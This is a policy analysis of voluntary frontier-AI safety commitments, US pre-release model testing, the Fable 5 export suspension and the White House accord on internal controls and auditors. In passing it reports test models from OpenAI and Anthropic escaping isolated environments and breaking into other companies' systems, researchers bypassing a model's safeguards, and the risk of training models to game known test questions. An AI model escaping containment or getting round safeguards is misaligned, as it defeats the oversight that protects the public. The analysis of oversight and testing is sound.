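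Even a perfect score could not show that a pledge had changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, for example, but they have strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a pledge, partly so that outsiders can see what changed because of it.

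### The frameworks that followed Seoul

The Seoul signatories had promised a published document, which is much easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed frameworks by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had them, according to the 2025 edition. The nine additions were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

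That growth is reasonable evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced companies, although rivals' example and the prospect of regulation probably helped. But six of the original 16 signatories were still missing from METR's list months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

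| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 |

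All twelve companies' frameworks allow for changes, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The other four, Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, had all agreed at the Seoul summit not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Naver and Cohere also left out capability thresholds. METR's count covers only what the companies wrote, so it cannot show whether the eight would halt development.

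### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review.

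Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make matters worse. If careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

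This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

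Critics say that Anthropic's staff encouraged that impression. A commenter under Karnofsky's post on LessWrong recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it, though he exempted Karnofsky from the complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI developer's safety pledge worthless. Both sides can be right, since a company can reserve the right in writing to change a policy while its employees describe it as a promise.

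Anthropic could give up its pledge by its own decision, whereas a bank that dislikes supervisory guidance has to wait for the regulators to withdraw it. Anthropic could also claim to have followed the Seoul procedure, because it published its reasons, although the pledge it gave up closely resembled the one it had made at Seoul. When a company changes its policy openly, a consumer protection authority has little to call deceptive, at least about what the company does afterwards.

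*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Anthropic announced and defended its decision in public, but no such body could make it keep the pledge. Rost describes voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest of the six institutional arrangements he compares, though these are one researcher's judgements.

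A company that has pledged to pause when it cannot meet the safeguards for a threshold also has a reason to decide that its model has not reached that threshold. Dropping the pledge weakens this incentive, so version 3.0 could in principle produce more candid risk reports, though that will depend heavily on the external reviewers. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy and lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 in the three months or so after the February change.

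The pledge had some force, because Anthropic had to explain itself and lost the trust of people who had believed it. But losing their trust is a much weaker sanction than losing a charter or a year of sales.

### Delayed effect through law

The pledges may also have mattered as a basis for later laws, which some of the people involved hoped for. The White House described its commitments in 2023 as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's announcement that the Seoul commitments would help to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. These statements do not show that the pledges led to any laws.

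The wording of later documents is better evidence, and METR sets passages from them beside the companies' frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU code of practice agree to define risk tiers by what a model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar frameworks before either text existed. GovAI goes further and describes the frameworks as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That description fits the EU code better than the Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, two years before the first framework.

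Similar wording does not prove that one text led to another, since lawmakers and companies may both have taken the idea from researchers such as METR. Accounts from the people who drafted the laws would be stronger evidence. Still, it was surely easier for California to require a framework once the largest developers had shown they could write one, and developers would have struggled to call the requirement impossible.

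The most demanding promise, Anthropic's pledge to pause, did not carry over in the same way. Anthropic gave it up after California had passed its law, and cited the lack of effective regulation as one of its reasons.

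## Pre-release testing of frontier models by the United States government

The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government in August 2024 went further than most of the safety pledges because they let officials examine models before release. No other developer joined them until May 2026. That summer the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and finished a testing framework that it has kept confidential.

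### The CAISI agreements

MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover pre-deployment evaluations and other research.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models the public has never seen, according to The Next Web. Developers often hand over a version with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do rather than how reliably it refuses. The testers look for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks.

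No statute requires a developer to take part, and a company can withdraw at any time. CAISI cannot delay a release or demand information. The Next Web suggests that developers cooperate to avoid legislation, but adds that this threat is weak while the administration says it prefers light regulation. The agreements look voluntary, since Google, Microsoft and xAI stayed out of them for 21 months without any reported penalty.

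Anthropic's Mythos model made officials much more interested in testing. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave it only to a small group of partners. The White House opposed the company's plan to widen that group. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The National Security Agency (NSA) used Mythos anyway.

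### Executive Order 14409

An early draft of President Trump's order on frontier models asked developers to submit them 90 days before release, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump called off the first planned signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This part of the order does not mention biological weapons or other dangers, although CAISI tests for some of them.

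Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe them as the period before public release, which comes later. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a trial with partners would therefore release the model to the public more than 30 days after giving the government access.

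The order sets no penalty for declining and does not specify what happens if a model does badly in the tests. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance, but the general provisions at the end of the order make this assurance less useful to a developer. They preserve agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. They also state that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on section 3(c) alone in court. Executive orders routinely contain such provisions, but the one preserving agency powers became important within ten days.

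Lawyers who read the order expected it to become less voluntary over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified and will not go through notice and comment. It added that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry joins. A legal commentary on Mondaq predicted that participation might prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. These predictions were based on the text of the order, before anyone could observe how officials would use it. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order to the New York Times as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to the IAPP.

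### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic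 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

Most of what the public knows about the reason comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company writes that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic maintains that this was a minor problem. It says it found the same flaws when it repeated the work with other models, including older ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, not to any of Mythos 5's special abilities.

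Anthropic still built a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. These are claims by the company whose products the government had suspended. CAISI could confirm or correct them, but by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports.

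Officials may have had reason to worry more than Anthropic did. Fable 5's safeguards kept ordinary users from reaching the abilities of Mythos 5, so even a small gap in them could have looked like a sign of a larger one. This is a guess, since the directive gave no reasons.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. In its announcement, Anthropic committed to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside the testers, contribute computing power, and report significant bypasses quickly. Some of these commitments continued existing work. Anthropic does not say whether the government made any of them a condition of lifting the controls. It also called for "strong regulation"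 that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. It said it was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad release, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

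Like the arrangement in the executive order, the preview gave early access to partners known to the government, but officials had not yet finished the framework. OpenAI also described a request rather than an order. OpenAI's delay is therefore good evidence of the administration's influence, but weaker evidence about the framework.

### The confidential framework

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the framework and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). A White House official told Politico that "many more" industry partners were involved. On 29 July, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that observers were still asking what the review would involve and whether it was truly voluntary.

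On 3 August the administration said it had met its deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had read them, or when companies would start using it. The next day officials privately reviewed the text with developers. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. A source told Fortune (2026) two days later that only a handful of companies had attended. The two accounts may describe the same meeting from different points of view, but smaller and open-source developers felt left out and worried that rules shaped with the largest companies would entrench those companies' position.

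A developer that has not seen the framework cannot prepare for it while designing a model, whereas a bank can read supervisory guidance and plan for it. The developer also cannot tell whether officials are asking more of it than of its rivals. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same complaint on behalf of open-source developers, most of whom did not see the framework in advance.

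Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to release it. The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold parts for national security, but argued that it must disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works. It also said that Congress could not sensibly write a law on testing without seeing the framework.

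A columnist at Semafor partly defended the secrecy. He agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but doubted that there was much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He thought the tests' practical purpose was to give the government early knowledge of coming models. That could help it with cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Testers have another good reason for some secrecy, since developers could train a model to do well on any questions they had seen.

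These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not who makes each decision, how long it takes, or how a developer can dispute a result. The columnist's account is also hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 preview, because the government could have had its head start without asking OpenAI to restrict the launch. He was giving his own opinion, and the White House did not answer repeated requests for comment from CBS News.

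In early September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review and called the process "productive". The public knows this only because he mentioned it. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Google had announced in July that it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

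On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had asked officials how much the industry had influenced the framework, which was still secret. By November, CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties might bring the centre more money and attention.

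### The argument that this is licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the progressive think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He argues that these powers amount to a licensing system, whatever the administration calls it, though he does not claim that any single step created a licence.

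Conner relies heavily on the order of events. The president disclaimed any licensing requirement on 2 June, and ten days later the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI restricted its launch at the government's request and then waited for clearance. Conner calls the controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". He accepts that the government may have had legitimate grounds for them and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly that officials can do this without a statute, public rules or court review, and could therefore also favour one company over another. The think tank signed the coalition's letter and is campaigning for a change in the law, so it is not neutral.

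The suspension of Fable 5 only weakly supports this argument. The Commerce Department acted under export control law, seven weeks before officials finished the framework. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, whereas a licensing authority would have stopped it before launch. Anthropic had had a testing agreement since 2024, and it says it spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the executive order. It does not say whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before the launch, but nothing in its account suggests that it had refused a request to submit the model, so the suspension does not show that the government punishes companies for refusing.

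Conner also writes that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits that description better, since Anthropic refused a specific request about military use and the Pentagon then penalized it. This shows that parts of the government will punish a frontier developer for refusing a request, but not that they would do so over testing, a much smaller demand that every large developer has so far accepted.

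But a measure that officials took for security reasons can still frighten other companies. Before 12 June, a developer could have assumed that the worst result of ignoring officials was bad publicity or a stricter law some years later. Afterwards, every developer knew that the Commerce Department could make a new model unsaleable within hours, without explaining why. Parrillo found similar pressure in other agencies, whatever the officials intended. A developer can feel this pressure even when an official's request doesn't meet the courts' tests for coercion.

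Cooperation had not protected Anthropic. If the government can suspend a model even after its developer has worked closely with officials, taking part in testing protects a developer less than Conner's account implies. A developer might still take part because testers could find a weakness before launch, when it would be much easier to fix. Anthropic's offer to let officials test its safeguards as well as its models fits this explanation.

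The GPT-5.6 preview is better evidence for Conner's view. OpenAI said it restricted the launch because the government asked it to, Altman made clear that the company had wanted something else, and OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. The company may still have found the request reasonable or wanted the government's goodwill. Nobody knows what officials would have done if it had launched anyway.

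The events suggest that the suspension began as a separate security measure and became a threat once other developers had seen it. By July, a frontier developer would have found it hard to refuse a request from the administration. A licensing system would go further by requiring permission for every covered model, but the difference would matter little to a company that had just received such a request.

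### The signs of a binding document

This evidence does not show whether the framework itself binds developers in practice. The clearest sign that it does would be a developer suffering a loss after declining to take part, but no such case is public. OpenAI did lose 13 days of general sales, but that was because it agreed to the government's request. Since nobody has to disclose who took part, a developer could decline, and even suffer a loss as a result, without outsiders finding out.

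Outsiders cannot judge whether officials reject a developer's own methods without knowing whether a company can submit its own cyber tests, or an outside evaluator's, in place of the classified ones. This seems unlikely for the decision on whether a model is covered, because a developer cannot show that its test is equivalent to one it has not seen. The talks over Fable 5 are a partial parallel. Anthropic argued that its original safeguards were sound, but the model became available again only after the company added a new filter. However, officials were using export controls at the time, and Anthropic may have added the filter because it was the quickest way to resolve the dispute.

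Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials cite the framework as a reason for adverse decisions, because the reviews are confidential. The directive against Anthropic cited national security authorities, and no framework existed at the time.

Outsiders can see only changes in the developers' conduct. OpenAI restricted a launch against its own wishes, and both OpenAI and Google have since submitted models before release. The restriction came before the framework was ready, and the later submissions may only continue what both companies had already agreed with CAISI. The evidence therefore suggests that pressure from officials influenced the companies more than the framework did. If the White House published the criteria, outsiders could check whether developers had changed their tests to match.

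### Congress and the limits of a deadline

Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026), led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration on 3 August. CyberScoop reported that they thought the administration had been too passive when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and had overstepped when it suspended Anthropic's models. They warned that customers who could not predict whether an American model would stay available might choose a Chinese one. In support, they noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, because many other things can move a share price.

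In the letter, the senators asked the administration nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They wanted to know what standards and legal powers officials use, how a company can submit evidence or appeal, and how officials tell an isolated safeguard failure from an unacceptable danger. In the seventh question, which bears most directly on whether the framework is voluntary, they asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to modify a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls if the developer does not comply. The question does not prove that anyone made such a threat, but a documented threat would be far better evidence for Conner's argument than the order of events.

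The senators concluded that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". Some Republicans also want closer oversight. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana urged the Treasury Secretary to consider ways for the government to see more of companies' unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

Several draft bills circulating by May would have made evaluation mandatory and let CAISI impose conditions on deployment, according to The Next Web. Conner names two later bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem. He wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, as long as the government discloses the restriction and the company can challenge it in court.

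*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, and override only state laws that are less strict. These changes rely more on disclosure and auditors than on government testers. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects of some bill, but Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

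Any law that requires testing before release has to settle what happens when the testers run out of time. If the law lets developers release their models once a deadline passes, it can bind them only as far as the testers have enough staff to find problems in time and some further power to act on what they find. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, four companies submit models in the same month, and the testers can properly examine only two. The other two models would reach the public largely unexamined. Their developers would have lost a month at most, and the government would have learned little.

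A shortage of staff has the opposite effect if a model cannot go on sale until the testers finish. The FDA has target dates for reviewing new drugs, but missing one does not automatically approve the drug, so the company loses sales while it waits. Frontier developers release models every few months, so an open-ended review by a small team could use up a large part of a model's useful life. Developers would then have a strong reason to do whatever the testers suggested. The executive order's 30-day limit formally protects them from such delays, but no published limit applied to OpenAI while it waited for permission to release GPT-5.6 widely.

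CAISI is poorly equipped for either kind of gate. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. It has lost staff and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The NSA may supply some of the missing capacity, since its director sets the threshold for covered models, but the framework's secrecy makes it impossible to tell how the two bodies divide the work.

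Testing is also becoming more work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. To catch serious mistakes along the way, testers have to examine every step the agent took, which takes much longer. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six developers agreed to hire outside auditors, who could take on some of this work. But Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role that leaves for the government's own testers.

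## The White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He posted the text online the same day, so outsiders can read what the companies promised, which they cannot do with the testing framework.

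### Four layers of control

The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text specifically mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that this monitoring works and the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from both and make sure the company acts on them.

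If a model under test escapes its isolated environment and reaches another company's server, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, monitoring should raise an alarm. The internal team should find out why the isolation failed and repair it, and the auditor should later check whether the repaired system would catch another attempt. The board committee would then hear about it from people who are not responsible for launching the model on time.

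Banks and public companies have long used this arrangement, as the National Law Review points out. But in banking, examiners later check whether it works. The accord names no agency to do that and sets no penalty. It has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods to use or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The company chooses and pays its own auditor. It doesn't have to publish the results, as PYMNTS, a financial news site, also notes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

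The Associated Press reported that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. As with the 2023 commitments, a company could therefore keep part of its promise without changing its practices.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Neither has faced any reported penalty for staying out of the accord. This is weak evidence that a large developer can decline, because not signing at a lunch is different from refusing a request.

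### The December deadlines

The September text set no timetable. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is the main federal consumer protection agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Two other officials later joined them as leaders, and Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord.

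In the week of the task force's first meeting, on 15 October, its four leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They were referring to incidents that companies report late or do not properly correct. The meeting produced no new rules.

Officials met the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House then announced dates for each of the four layers. A Reuters summary carried by CNA (2026) quotes parts of the White House statement.

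| Layer | Promise in September | Milestone in December | Verb in December | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Implement them | Announce a process for implementing them | "Agreed" (Reuters's word) | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Implement them | Have minimum internal standards for them | "Committed" (White House) | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Empower one | Form one | "Agreed" (Reuters's word) | 31 December 2026 |
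| Outside auditor | Work with one on independent assessments | Hire one | "Agreed" (Reuters's word) | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Designate one | Have it meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" (White House) | 31 January 2027 |

The September text ended with a firm promise covering all four layers: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". In December the companies got a date for the board committee but only had to "aim" to meet it. The White House still used the word "committed" for the internal controls, but only about having minimum standards for them, which is a weaker commitment than having the controls.

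The deadlines also come in an odd order, with each company due to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The board committee could hold its first review on the day those standards are due. Reuters mentions no date for a finished audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an outsider has examined anything.

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, which Semafor still described as nonbinding. None of the deadlines had passed when these reports appeared in early December.

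### How a promise becomes enforceable

The government can punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise without passing a new rule. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, which can include misleading customers about the company's own safety work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord gets its force from this ban.

The FTC explained what it has to show in its Policy Statement on Deception of 1983:

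- A company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would have been misled.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what the consumer bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It normally presumes that express claims are material, though the company can argue otherwise.

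Privacy Shield is a good precedent. It was a voluntary programme that American companies could join from 2016 to receive personal data from the European Union. Members had to declare publicly that they would follow the programme's principles, and the FTC brought cases against companies that made this claim falsely. Many of these cases were simple because the company had let its membership lapse or had never completed the application, which an official could check against a list. It is nearly as easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to check whether its controls are "robust".

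### A worked example

Suppose a signatory writes on its website in mid-December: "We commit to having an independent auditor of our safety controls in place by 31 December." By February it has not hired one, and the page is still up.

The FTC would first have to show that the company made the promise, which is easy here because the company published it. If the only source were the White House's account of the December meeting, the company could reply that officials had summarised a discussion in their own words. The company's executive signed the September accord, but that text contains no date.

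The FTC must next show that the promise was misleading. This is hard because a company's later failure to keep a promise does not by itself make the promise false when made. The FTC could argue that the promise implied a real intention and a workable plan, which the company lacked. Emails showing that nobody had set aside money or approached an auditor would be strong evidence for this, while a signed contract with an auditor who withdrew on 29 December would support the company. A simpler argument is that a customer who reads the page in February will reasonably but wrongly conclude that an auditor is in place.

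The company's best defence is probably that the promise was not material, because most people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, and few will have heard of the accord. The FTC could respond that buyers such as banks and hospitals have to consider whether a supplier's product is safe. It could also argue that the signatories themselves expected customers to care. They wrote that companies should develop the technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted that the promised controls and audits "should give people more confidence" (his post appears in The Western Journal).

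If the sentence instead read "We aim to have an independent auditor in place by 31 December," the company would be claiming only that it has a goal, and missing the date would not prove that claim false. The FTC would need evidence that the company never seriously tried, or that the rest of the page led readers to think an auditor was certain. Under the firmer wording, the missed date would at least help prove the FTC's case. Companies' lawyers know this, which may be why the board committee's deadline is worded as an aim, though nobody has said so publicly.

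If the FTC won the case, it would not immediately cost the company much. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order forbidding further false claims and generally cannot impose a fine. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. The serious penalties come when a company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to an FTC privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order.

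The 2012 order also made Facebook hire an independent assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. An AI company that falsely claimed to have an auditor could end up under a similar order, which would legally require it to hire one. But an investigation and settlement can easily take more than a year, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

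The FTC was already investigating AI developers when Trump announced the accord. On 30 September, an official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and others, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and had begun before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

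If Axios is right, the inquiry started before the accord, so it cannot have begun as an attempt to enforce it. The FTC could still widen the inquiry. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so it could find out whether a company has an auditor and what the auditor found, even if the company publishes nothing.

### Whether this gives the government enough power

The Cato Institute thinks that public promises backed by FTC enforcement may give the government "enough teeth to punish bad actors" while leaving companies free to choose their methods and auditors. It adds that audits could help a court decide, after an accident, whether a company had been reckless or had run into a problem nobody foresaw.

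The National Law Review takes nearly the opposite view, that "there is no legal consequence for failing to comply". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wants legal liability and regulation instead, because he thinks competition pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

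The National Law Review is right about the accord itself, but it overlooks what can happen when a company falsely claims to follow it. Cato is right that the FTC can act on such a claim, though the FTC's power is strongest on the least important questions. It could easily establish that a company had no auditor or no board committee, but it would struggle to show that the controls were not "robust", because the accord sets no standard for them. A company could hire a small consultancy, give it two weeks and limited access, and truthfully announce that it had an outside auditor.

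The threat also applies only to companies that make promises. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so the FTC could not accuse them of breaking the accord, although it could still act on other safety claims they make. A signatory can protect itself by promising less, or by openly withdrawing a promise before it becomes misleading, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Officials can also apply pressure through export controls, which took Anthropic's models off the market in June. The accord doesn't specify whether a company that broke it would face only fines or be banned in practice through such export controls. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a company's internal controls are robust, or whether a good audit protects the company from legal action. Cato raises these questions. It otherwise likes the accord but fears that the gaps give the executive "wide latitude" to punish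 companies with little justification.

This may be the larger source of pressure on the signatories. The choice between "aim" and "commit" could decide an FTC case, but it offers little protection from export controls. The timing adds to the pressure, because both of the accord's deadlines fall within the 120 days from mid-October that the task force gave itself to settle how the government should handle the technology. No official has publicly threatened a signatory over the accord, and no company has reported a loss for ignoring it, so this pressure remains an inference from the government's behaviour in June.

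### Large companies writing the rules

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the accord was Zuckerberg's idea. According to Stan, it grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent around a draft before the lunch. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text; Meta declined to comment to the outlet. The process took about a week, with no public comment period.

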